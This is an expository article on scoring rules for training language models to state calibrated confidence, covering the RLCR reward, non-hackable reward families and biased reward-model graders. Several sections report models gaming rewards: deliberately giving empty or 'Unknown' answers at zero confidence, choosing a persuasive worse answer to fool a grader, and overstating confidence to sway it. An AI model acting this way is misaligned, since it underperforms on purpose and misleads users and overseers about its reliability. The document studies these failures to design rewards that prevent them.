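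The logarithmic score, ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, has the weight 1/(t(1 − t)). This weight is 4 at a price of 0.5 and about 101 at a price of 0.99, so the score depends heavily on bets at prices near 0 or 1. The payoffs cannot start from zero at c = 0, as they did for uniform prices, because the gains from bets on a right answer at prices near 0 would add up to infinity. Instead, the score for a right answer is its maximum, reached at c = 1, minus the gains from the bets that a lower report misses. A model that states 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. Frongillo and Kash allow infinite values in their theorem almost entirely to accommodate this score.

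*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks this weighting numerically while comparing ways of combining several forecasts into one. In a betting game with logarithmic scores, it measures how far each combination falls short of an ideal forecaster, then recalculates the shortfall by adding up the extra losses at every decision threshold, weighted by 1/(t(1 − t)). The two results agree to four decimal places. For a simple average of the forecasts in one test setting, both are 0.0891 bits per round.

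*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds rewards for language models from a slightly different bet. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns 0. These are the payoffs of the bet at price t, divided by 1 − t. Weighting every threshold equally gives a score of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which the paper calls the Brier-log hybrid. It differs from the RLCR reward because the stakes of the rescaled bet grow with t.

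All three scores are strictly proper, but they penalise errors differently. The table shows the average penalty for each of two misreports when p = 0.7. The scale of each score is arbitrary, so only penalties in the same row are comparable.

| Score | Weight on price t | If right | If wrong | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR reward | 2 | 2c − c² | −c² | 0.040 | 0.040 |
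| Brier-log hybrid | 1/(1 − t) | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0.130 | 0.047 |
| Logarithmic score | 1/(t(1 − t)) | ln c | ln(1 − c) | 0.154 | 0.082 |

The hybrid penalises overstating by 0.2 almost three times as much as understating by 0.2. Its weight rises with the price, so it penalises overstating more at every value of p. The logarithmic score is symmetric around 0.5, so it penalises understating more for beliefs below 0.5. These differences wouldn't matter if a model always reported p exactly, but training rarely achieves that. Tan and colleagues found that models tended to err in the direction their reward penalised less.

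*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes weights for scoring AI agents that estimate their chance of completing a task with many steps. The weights are proportional to t(1 − t)³, which peaks at a price of 0.25, and are meant to discourage overconfidence, since an overconfident agent may carry on when it should hand the task to a person. With the total weight set to 1, stating 0.3 when the true chance p is 0.1 lowers the expected score by about 0.041, roughly twice as much as under uniform prices. Stating 0.9 when p is 0.7 lowers it by only about 0.002, a tenth of the uniform figure, because prices in that range carry very little weight. These weights are therefore useful for catching agents that overstate a very low chance of success, but they do little about agents that exaggerate a good one.

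### One theorem for scores and mechanisms

The theorem of Frongillo and Kash puts all these scores, and truthful mechanisms too, into one form. Let G(p) be the expected payoff of an honest agent whose private information is p. The payoff rule is truthful if and only if G is convex and an agent with information p who reports c expects

G(c) + d(c)·(p − c),

where d(c) is a subgradient of G at c. A subgradient is the slope of a straight line that touches the curve at c and never rises above it. Where the curve is smooth there is only one such slope, the derivative.

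For the RLCR reward, G(p) = p² and d(c) = 2c. The tangent to the curve at 0.9 is 0.81 + 1.8(p − 0.9). At p = 0.7, the tangent's height is 0.45, the expected reward we found earlier for stating 0.9, and the curve's height is 0.49, the expected reward for stating 0.7. The tangent at any stated confidence c is c² + 2c(p − c), which also gives the scores. A right answer (p = 1) scores c² + 2c(1 − c) = 2c − c², and a wrong answer (p = 0) scores c² − 2c² = −c².

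This picture shows one half of the proof. The payoff from a false report lies on a line that never rises above G, so it can't beat the honest payoff. The other half starts from a truthful rule. G is then the maximum of the straight lines for all possible reports, so it is convex. The line for report c touches G at p = c and never rises above it, so its slope is a subgradient of G at that point.

In a mechanism that sells a divisible good, the slope is the quantity the agent receives. In a scoring rule, it is the stake, which is the difference between the scores for a right and a wrong answer, S₁(c) − S₀(c). Under the RLCR reward, the stake is 2c, because a report of c buys two bets at each price up to c. Schervish's weight m(t) is the rate at which the slope increases, which is the second derivative of G when G is smooth.

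With a single price t, the honest payoff G(p) is zero for beliefs p up to t and p − t above it, so its graph is two straight lines with a kink at t. Any slope between 0 and 1 is a subgradient at the kink, because a model with belief t is indifferent between buying and declining. All reports along the same straight section do equally well, so the score isn't strictly proper. Strict properness requires G to have no straight sections, which is true of the logarithmic score, where G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

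Many other curves would also work. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious general reason to prefer one strictly proper score to another, and warns that different scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Healy gives an argument for the quadratic score when payments must stay between 0 and 1. The slope of G then lies between −1 and 1, so the weights over all prices add up to at most 2. The quadratic score, 1 minus the squared gap, reaches this maximum and spreads the weight evenly. Any other score within the same limits has less weight at some price, and so gives a weaker incentive for honesty near that belief. The RLCR reward has the same weights as the quadratic score because the two differ only by an amount that depends on the result.

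A model that can state only whole percentages, or only multiples of 10%, may be unable to state p exactly. Frongillo and Kash note that such an agent will choose a nearby report, though not necessarily the nearest. If p = 0.99 and the model must state a multiple of 10%, its best report is 100% under the RLCR reward but 90% under the logarithmic score, where reporting 100% carries a 1% chance of an infinite loss. Healy states that only quadratic scores always make the nearest available report the best one.

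## What if the model also chooses the answer it is rating?

The betting argument assumes that the answer already exists. In that case, developers can add to the score any amount that depends on the result but not on the stated confidence c, and the model still does best to state its true belief p. But a policy model also writes the answer, so it has some control over the result. If the added amount favors wrong answers, the model can gain by giving one.

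### How a deliberate failure can pay

Suppose developers reward only calibration, using minus the squared gap between the stated confidence c and the result. This is the RLCR reward without the point for a correct answer. A model that honestly states its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 at p = 0.7. If it leaves the answer blank and states 0%, it is also being honest, but it gets 0, the highest reward available. The expected reward is highest when the result is certain, and a model can nearly always give an answer that is certain to fail.

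Damani and colleagues tried this reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They had already trained it to answer 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its measured calibration was perfect because its confidence matched its accuracy.

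A point for each correct answer does not always solve the problem. If developers add one point to the logarithmic score, a right answer earns 1 + ln c and a wrong one earns ln(1 − c). A model that tries its best and states p then expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.3 this is 0.300 − 0.361 − 0.250, or about −0.31. A deliberate failure with a stated confidence near 0 scores about 0. Trying scores higher only if p is above roughly 0.65.

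Damani and colleagues built a small game to test whether training would find this loophole. Each draw picks one of five options, with fixed but unknown probabilities. The model sees up to five past draws and can either predict the next one or answer −1, which is always wrong, with a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic score plus one point, the model answered −1 almost every time and its accuracy was zero. Under the RLCR reward, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% for RLCR, so a model does not always learn to give wrong answers when the reward favors them.

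### The RLCR theorem

If an answer has probability p of being right, stating confidence c gives an expected RLCR reward of p² − (c − p)². Stating p is therefore best for any given answer, and the expected reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's probability, even when it can change the answer and the confidence together. Abstaining, if the grader counts it as wrong, earns at most 0.

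Damani and colleagues prove a more general version. The slope of the honest payoff G(p) is the stake, S₁(p) − S₀(p). So if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence, the honest payoff never falls as p rises.

The bonus for a right answer must cover any extra penalty that a right answer gets compared with a wrong one at the same confidence c. The squared-gap penalty is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. The extra penalty is 1 − 2c, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. Under the logarithmic score, the extra penalty is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough at every confidence.

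### Accuracy and calibration under RLCR

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions or 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the HotpotQA questions and both from another third, so that the correct answer would often be uncertain. The grader compared each answer with the answer key, by exact match on HotpotQA and with a program on the mathematics problems.

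They compared RLCR with the original model and with a model trained with only the correctness reward. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The "other tasks" in the table are six datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

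| Training data | Method | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
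| Mathematics | Original model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on the training task by less than one percentage point and greatly reduced calibration error. On other tasks, calibration error was still above 0.2, which is large for anyone relying on the model's stated confidence.

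A model that always stated its average accuracy would have a calibration error of zero, even though its confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA the figure was 69% for RLCR and 50%, no better than chance, for the correctness reward. On mathematics the classifier did better than RLCR, with 78% against 67%.

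Most of the RLCR model's improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the analysis of its uncertainty that it wrote before stating a confidence. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-trained model to write such an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

One variant lost accuracy for a reason unrelated to the loophole. The researchers trained it on 500 sample analyses of uncertainty before RLCR training on mathematics, and its accuracy on other tasks was only 43.8%. They found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line of instructions raised accuracy to 49.8%.

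Developers can also close the loophole by applying the calibration reward only to the analysis and the confidence, so that it doesn't directly train the answer. Damani and colleagues tested this on the correctness-trained HotpotQA model. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

### Which rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues characterise all the smooth rewards that give a model no reason to fail on purpose. They call a pair of rewards, S₁(c) and S₀(c), strictly non-hackable if it has three properties:

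1. *Interpretability.* S₁ rises with c and S₀ falls.
2. *Proper scoring.* For every belief p, stating p is the only best report.
3. *Best effort.* The honest payoff G(p) rises with p.

A weakly non-hackable pair may have ties and flat stretches. The correctness reward is an example, since it never rewards failure but does not depend on c. Tan and colleagues also show that interpretability follows from proper scoring, so only the other two properties need checking.

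If G is higher at 0.2 than at 0.4, a model with a 40% chance of success can gain by failing on purpose. It could try on half the questions, write gibberish on the rest, and state 20% confidence every time. It would be right 20% of the time, so its confidence would be calibrated, and it would earn G(0.2) instead of G(0.4). Because G is convex, its highest value between 0 and the model's chance of success, p, is at one end of that range, so the model earns the most either by trying every time or by failing every time.

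A pair of rewards is weakly non-hackable if and only if it meets three conditions:

- S₁′(c)/(1 − c) = −S₀′(c)/c at every c between 0 and 1.
- This common value, the weight m(c), is never negative.
- S₁(0) ≥ S₀(0), where both values are limits as c approaches 0.

The first two conditions make the score proper, since they describe bets with nonnegative weights. The third prevents deliberate failure. Comparing the rewards at zero confidence is enough because the stake S₁(c) − S₀(c) never falls as c rises. If the weight is positive everywhere, the pair is strictly non-hackable.

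The third condition limits how heavily developers can penalise miscalibration. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and they subtract k times the squared gap between confidence and outcome. At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k can't exceed 1. The RLCR reward, with k = 1, is at the limit. At k = 2, the expected honest payoff is p(2p − 1), which is −0.12 at p = 0.3. It rises once p passes 0.25, but until p reaches 0.5 it stays below zero, which the model can earn by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence.

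Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with rewards on both sides of this limit. They used two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, and a version of HotpotQA with some sources missing. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Reward | Failing pays if p is below | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
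| Correctness only | never | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR (k = 1) | never | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared gap with k = 2 | 0.50 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic score plus one point | 0.65 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared gap, no correctness point | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The HotpotQA results closely match the theory. With k = 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where p is more often below 0.5. The logarithmic score, which has a higher break-even point, lowered accuracy more at every difficulty level. By the end of training, models trained with such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

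The mathematics results are less consistent. On hard BigMath problems the model was right only about a third of the time, so failing would often have earned more reward with k = 2, yet accuracy barely changed. On DeepMath the same reward drove accuracy to zero even on easy problems, where the correctness reward produced 53%, so the model must have given up on some problems that were worth attempting. The break-even point shows when failing earns more reward, but it doesn't predict whether a model will learn that strategy in a given training run or use it only on problems where it helps.

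Limiting the confidence levels a model may report can make the logarithmic score safe. Tan and colleagues set a minimum confidence of 1/202 and reduced the weight on the logarithmic score to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. Under these rules, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Accuracy stayed close to what the correctness reward produced on all four datasets.

A non-hackable reward can still come with a loss of accuracy. Under the Brier-log hybrid, which is strictly non-hackable, accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 33%. Deliberate failure did not earn the most reward there, but the incentive to try may have been too weak. All three rewards favor trying over failing, but by very different margins. At p = 0.5, an honest model's expected reward is 0.5 under the correctness reward, 0.25 under RLCR and only 0.15 under the hybrid.

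### Exams that penalise wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on hard exam questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) points out that most popular tests give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing is then a dominant strategy. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

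The proposed remedy is to give partial credit t for abstaining or, equivalently, to penalise errors. Both are the bet at price t on a different scale.

| Version | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 |
| Bet at price t | 1 − t | 0 | −t |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) |

Subtracting t from every entry in the first row gives the second, and dividing the second by 1 − t gives the third. Neither change affects which choice is best, so in all three rows answering beats abstaining exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three marks in the third row.

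A bidder can submit a sealed bid without knowing the price, because the auctioneer applies it afterwards. But a model choosing between answering and abstaining needs to know the threshold t beforehand. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question.

They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple method for reducing errors. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. The researchers then stated the rubric, with t set to 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. At t = 0, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The method now scored higher than a single answer for every model at every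 setting. Without the method, all four models had negative scores when the penalty for an error was three or nine marks, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

Training with a single abstention threshold teaches a model little about confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model with half a point for abstaining, then told it never to abstain and to state its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.37 for a model trained with the correctness reward and 0.03 for one trained with RLCR.

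### Every safe reward is a mixture of exams

Suppose developers ask the model for a confidence c in its answer and grade it on exams with many different thresholds t, counting the answer on every exam where t is below c. In the penalty version, an honest model whose answer has probability p of being correct has an expected score of zero on an exam with t above p, and (p − t)/(1 − t) on one with t below p. Neither score falls as p rises, so no weighted sum of these exams can reward deliberate failure.

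With weight w(t) on the exam with threshold t, the total rewards are

S₁(c) = a₁ + ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt,

S₀(c) = a₀ − ∫₀ᶜ w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt.

The constants a₁ and a₀ are fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues prove that the weakly non-hackable rewards are exactly those of this form with a₁ ≥ a₀ and w(t) never negative. The result follows from the three conditions. A proper score changes with c just as a collection of bets does, and each bet is a rescaled exam, with w(t) = (1 − t)·m(t). This leaves only the two rewards at zero confidence, and the third condition requires the reward for a right answer to be at least as large as the reward for a wrong one.

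The RLCR reward has w(t) = 2(1 − t) and a₁ = a₀ = 0. The correctness reward has no exams, only a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0. Rewarding calibration alone uses the same exams as RLCR but sets a₁ = −1, which subtracts one point for every right answer. The ordinary logarithmic score is not in the family because its w(t) would be 1/t, which gives an infinite total near zero.

### Training models to state confidence

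*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, by Wu and colleagues, puts these mixtures into practice. They first wrote a different threshold into each training prompt, which worked poorly. They then had the model answer every question and state a confidence, and averaged the exam score over all thresholds. If the thresholds are weighted equally and the score is the version that gives credit for abstaining, this average equals the RLCR reward, up to scale and a constant.

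A second version puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 and gives a logarithmic score, with the stated confidence limited to between a small number ε and 1 − ε. At the lowest confidence, right and wrong answers earn the same score, so this version avoids the loophole in the ordinary logarithmic score.

A third method takes the confidence from a different network. The training algorithm PPO uses a critic, a network that learns to predict the reward a response will receive. If the reward is for correctness, that prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. The critic learns by reducing its squared error and does not write the answer, so it can't improve its score by making the answer wrong.

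Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They measured a smoothed version of calibration error, which avoids sorting answers into groups.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer rated above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1% | 0.632 | 72% |
| Correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 79% |
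| Stated confidence, RLCR reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 90% |
| Stated confidence, limited logarithmic score | 36.4% | 0.174 | 85% |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.061 | 88% |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 68.0% | 0.160 | 71% |

As the theory would predict, models trained with either confidence reward were at least as accurate as the one trained with the correctness reward. The small trained model was also better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, though it solved far fewer problems. The critic had the lowest calibration error here, but on SimpleQA, an unfamiliar task, its error was 0.665, compared with 0.459 for the model trained with the RLCR reward and 0.821 for the original. The RLCR model answered only 5.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so an error of 0.459 means it was still far too confident.

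The same researchers also asked the model for its confidence in each step of a solution. They had no answer key for the steps, so they combined the confidences into one figure and scored that against the final result. If the confidences are multiplied, ten steps at 80% each give about 11% overall, which may be a sensible figure for the whole solution even if 80% is wrong for most of the steps. Any other set of step confidences with the same product earns the same reward, so the model has no incentive to be honest about each step. Using the lowest confidence instead of the product worked better, reducing the calibration error for individual steps to 0.258, compared with 0.311 for the product and 0.456 for the original model. But it has a similar weakness, because raising any confidence other than the lowest doesn't change the score.

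### Several answers, or a second confidence

Some questions have several plausible answers, such as a diagnosis from incomplete symptoms. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to a list of K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared gap, so each answer's squared gap has a weight of 1/K, within the safe limit of 1. A model does best to list the K answers most likely to be right and state its true belief in each. The answers must differ, or the model could collect the reward for its best answer K times by repeating it.

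The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to list three diagnoses for each patient in a medical dataset. The lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 when an ordinary RLCR model answered three separate times, and used fewer than half as many tokens. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the ordinary model.

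Lee and Lee (2026) found in *RL-ARC* that RLCR sometimes reduces accuracy more than Damani and colleagues reported. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.9% with the correctness reward and 54.8% with RLCR. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 59.5% and 52.1%, respectively.

Their alternative has the model report a second number, r, its confidence that its reasoning is correct. They subtract a(c − r)² from the RLCR reward if the answer is right and b·r² if it is wrong, where a and b are weights the developers choose. On mathematics, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 56.5% and reduced its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.18. The Llama model's accuracy rose to 56.7%, and its calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

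The new reward is no longer proper when both weights are positive. Take a = b = 1. For a given c, the model loses least by stating r = pc, which leaves an average penalty of p(1 − p)c². The expected reward is then

2pc − c² − p(1 − p)c²,

which is highest at c = p/(1 + p(1 − p)). A model with a true belief of 70% does best to state about 58%.

Lee and Lee's comparisons suggest that the gain in calibration did not depend on an incentive to understate confidence, although such an incentive might improve calibration by offsetting these models' tendency to be overconfident. With only the penalty on wrong answers, the model can avoid the penalty by setting r to 0, and stating p is again best. That version had a calibration error of 0.15 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.16 with both penalties and 0.20 with RLCR.

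## Can a learned reward model meet the two conditions?

Unlike an answer key, a reward model used as the grader may give a different verdict depending on the policy model's stated confidence c, because nothing in its design prevents this. If c affects the verdict, the reward violates the first of Nisan's two conditions, that an agent's report must not change the price of an outcome.

### A grader that errs without seeing the confidence

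Suppose the reward model sees only the question and the answer. It fails 10% of right answers and passes 20% of wrong ones, and the developers use its verdict in the RLCR reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right (p = 0.6) then passes with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The reward now depends on passing, so the best report is 0.62. An honest report of 0.6 lowers the expected reward by only 0.02² = 0.0004.

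Stating c still amounts to buying bets at prices the model can't influence, but the bets now pay out when the answer passes. With these error rates, the best report is 0.2 + 0.7p, which ranges from 0.2 when p = 0 to 0.9 when p = 1. Developers who have measured the error rates on questions with known answers can recover the model's belief from its report. For example, a report of 0.62 implies a belief of (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.6.

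This correction assumes that the grader errs equally often on every answer. Suppose the policy model could give a second answer that has a 50% chance of being right but is so persuasive that the grader would pass it half the time even if it were wrong. It passes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, for an expected reward of 0.70² = 0.49. The better answer has an expected reward of 0.62², or about 0.38. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the worse answer and stating 70%, which accurately forecasts the verdict but overstates the answer's chance of being right.

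### A grader that confidence can sway

Now suppose the grader does see c, and passes wrong answers with probability 0.5c. It still fails 10% of right answers. At p = 0.6, the chance of passing is 0.54 + 0.2c, and the expected RLCR reward is

2c(0.54 + 0.2c) − c² = 1.08c − 0.6c².

This reaches its maximum of 0.486 at c = 0.9. An honest report earns 0.432. The difference of 0.054 is the regret of honesty, the most the model could gain by misreporting. An answer stated at 90% passes 72% of the time and is right 60% of the time, so the report that earns the most overstates both probabilities.

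The effective price of every bet the model buys now depends on its stated confidence c, and raising c lowers that price. Suppose a bet is priced at 0.5. If the model states 0.6, its answer passes 66% of the time, 6 points more often than it is right, so the bet is as good as a bet on correctness priced at 0.44. If the model states 0.9, the gap is 12 points and the equivalent price is 0.38.

| True belief p | Best report, grader cannot see c | Regret of honesty | Best report, grader swayed by c | Regret of honesty |
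|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.029 | 0.9 | 0.064 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.012 | 0.9 | 0.108 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.0004 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0 |

With the second grader, the best report is 0.9 whatever the model believes, so the developers learn nothing from c. A wrong answer receives zero reward on average at every stated confidence, because the extra passes exactly cancel the penalty for overconfidence. A milder bias distorts the report less. If the share of wrong answers that pass rose only from 15% at c = 0 to 25% at c = 1, a model with p = 0.6 would do best to state about 0.65.

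### Evidence that graders favour confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on pairs of responses that differed only in stated confidence. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response, and added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10. They gave one copy of each response a random confidence from 7 to 10 and the other a random one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even for rejected responses. Under a proper scoring rule, the reward for a wrong answer cannot rise with the stated confidence c, so this preference was backwards wherever a rejected response was wrong.

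Hedging in words has a similar effect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the best available. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers and measured how often each model still scored the correct answer higher than a plainly stated wrong one. Over four sets of multiple-choice questions, that rate fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The oldest model dropped least, by 9.4 points, but it had less accuracy to lose, since even without hedging it did no better than chance on a mathematics test. The other four dropped by between 22.6 and 30.6 points.

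An ideal grader would prefer a hedged wrong answer to an unhedged one. The reward model that led a public ranking at the time preferred the hedged one on at most 10% of the questions in each set, and on only 0.7% of the mathematics questions. A model from the Allen Institute for AI was the one clear exception, preferring the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on one set.

Giving the grader the correct answer does not always help. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), language models judged whether a response was correct, given the question and a reference answer. The table shows how often each judge accepted 844 correct GPT-4 responses, with and without added hedges that left the content unchanged.

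| Judge | Plain wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Larger models were usually steadier, but GPT-4o was a clear exception. These judges date from 2024. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) finds that the effect of assertive wording on newer judges depends heavily on the prompting method. Making one candidate answer sound more confident shifted verdicts by 0 to 2 percentage points under the most robust method and by 8 to 14 under the least robust.

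Part of the bias comes from the human choices that reward models learn from. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined an open reward model that gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In its training datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Confident phrases were also slightly more common among the rejected responses, so people were marking down hedges rather than rewarding certainty. This still favours overconfidence, because readers take plain wording as a sign of certainty. When people in the study saw answers to difficult trivia questions, they relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on confident ones.

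People also miss more factual errors when text is assertive. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by having language models write in an assertive or a cautious style, then comparing the errors that paid annotators reported with their own careful checks. By contrast, the human judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* were right 87% of the time with or without hedges. They had a reference answer, which probably explains the difference.

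### Retraining or editing the grader

Leng and colleagues trained policy models with these biased graders and with two repairs. The table gives results for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The last two columns show how often a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one (50% is chance).

| Training | Calibration error, CommonsenseQA | Calibration error, TruthfulQA | Right above wrong, CommonsenseQA | Right above wrong, TruthfulQA |
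|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 0.461 | 59% | 55% |
| Ordinary reward model, no stated confidence in training | 0.173 | 0.425 | 58% | 54% |
| Ordinary reward model, stated confidence in some responses | 0.222 | 0.548 | 51% | 52% |
| Retrained reward model | 0.121 | 0.399 | 56% | 58% |
| Confidence removed before grading, then a linear adjustment | 0.046 | 0.349 | 58% | 49% |

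The third row most closely matches the example of the swayed grader. Once the reward model could see the stated confidence during training, calibration got worse and confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The effect was less consistent for a second policy model, Mistral-7B.

The first repair retrains the reward model on copies of the same response that state different confidence levels. The reward model learns to score the high-confidence copy higher if people preferred the response, and the low-confidence copy higher if they rejected it. This corrects the direction of the bias, but honesty also depends on the size of the rewards. A reward model that added the stated confidence c for a right answer and subtracted c for a wrong one would order every training pair correctly, but because this reward is linear, the report that maximizes expected reward is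 always 0% or 100%.

The second repair removes the confidence before the reward model scores the response. If r is the resulting score and A is a running average of recent scores, the policy model receives

r + 2(r − A)(c − 0.5).

This formula is also linear in c, so the policy model does best to state 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below. At c = 0 the formula equals A whatever r is, so a model can get the average score however poor its answer. The method still had the lowest calibration errors in the table. On TruthfulQA, however, its confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, so the gain there came from lower stated confidence overall.

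Fein and colleagues edited the reward models' internal activations instead of retraining the models. They averaged the activations for hedged answers and for the same answers stated plainly, used the difference between the two averages as the "hedging" direction, and removed the activations' component along it before each model computed its reward. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to nearly zero, and each model's penalty ended up between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

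The edit was less reliable for explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. The researchers measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had identified the right answer. The edit raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, and only a half-strength edit avoided the harm. Even after a successful edit, the reward may still depend on confidence expressed in some other way, and a policy model trained against the edited reward model could learn wording that the researchers did not test.

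### A fixed formula on top of a learned verdict

Developers can score confidence with a fixed formula, such as the RLCR reward, instead of relying on the network to do it correctly. The reward model reads the question and the answer and returns pass or fail, and the formula combines that verdict with c. The best report is then the chance of passing, whatever the network has learned. Damani and colleagues used this structure with an answer key in place of the reward model.

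After the number is removed, the answer still contains words such as "certainly" and "possibly". If those words affect the verdict, the policy model does best to write assertively, which misleads the reader, and then state its true chance of passing. Developers can prevent this by grading only a short final answer in a fixed format, which is practical for a name or a quantity but not for an essay.

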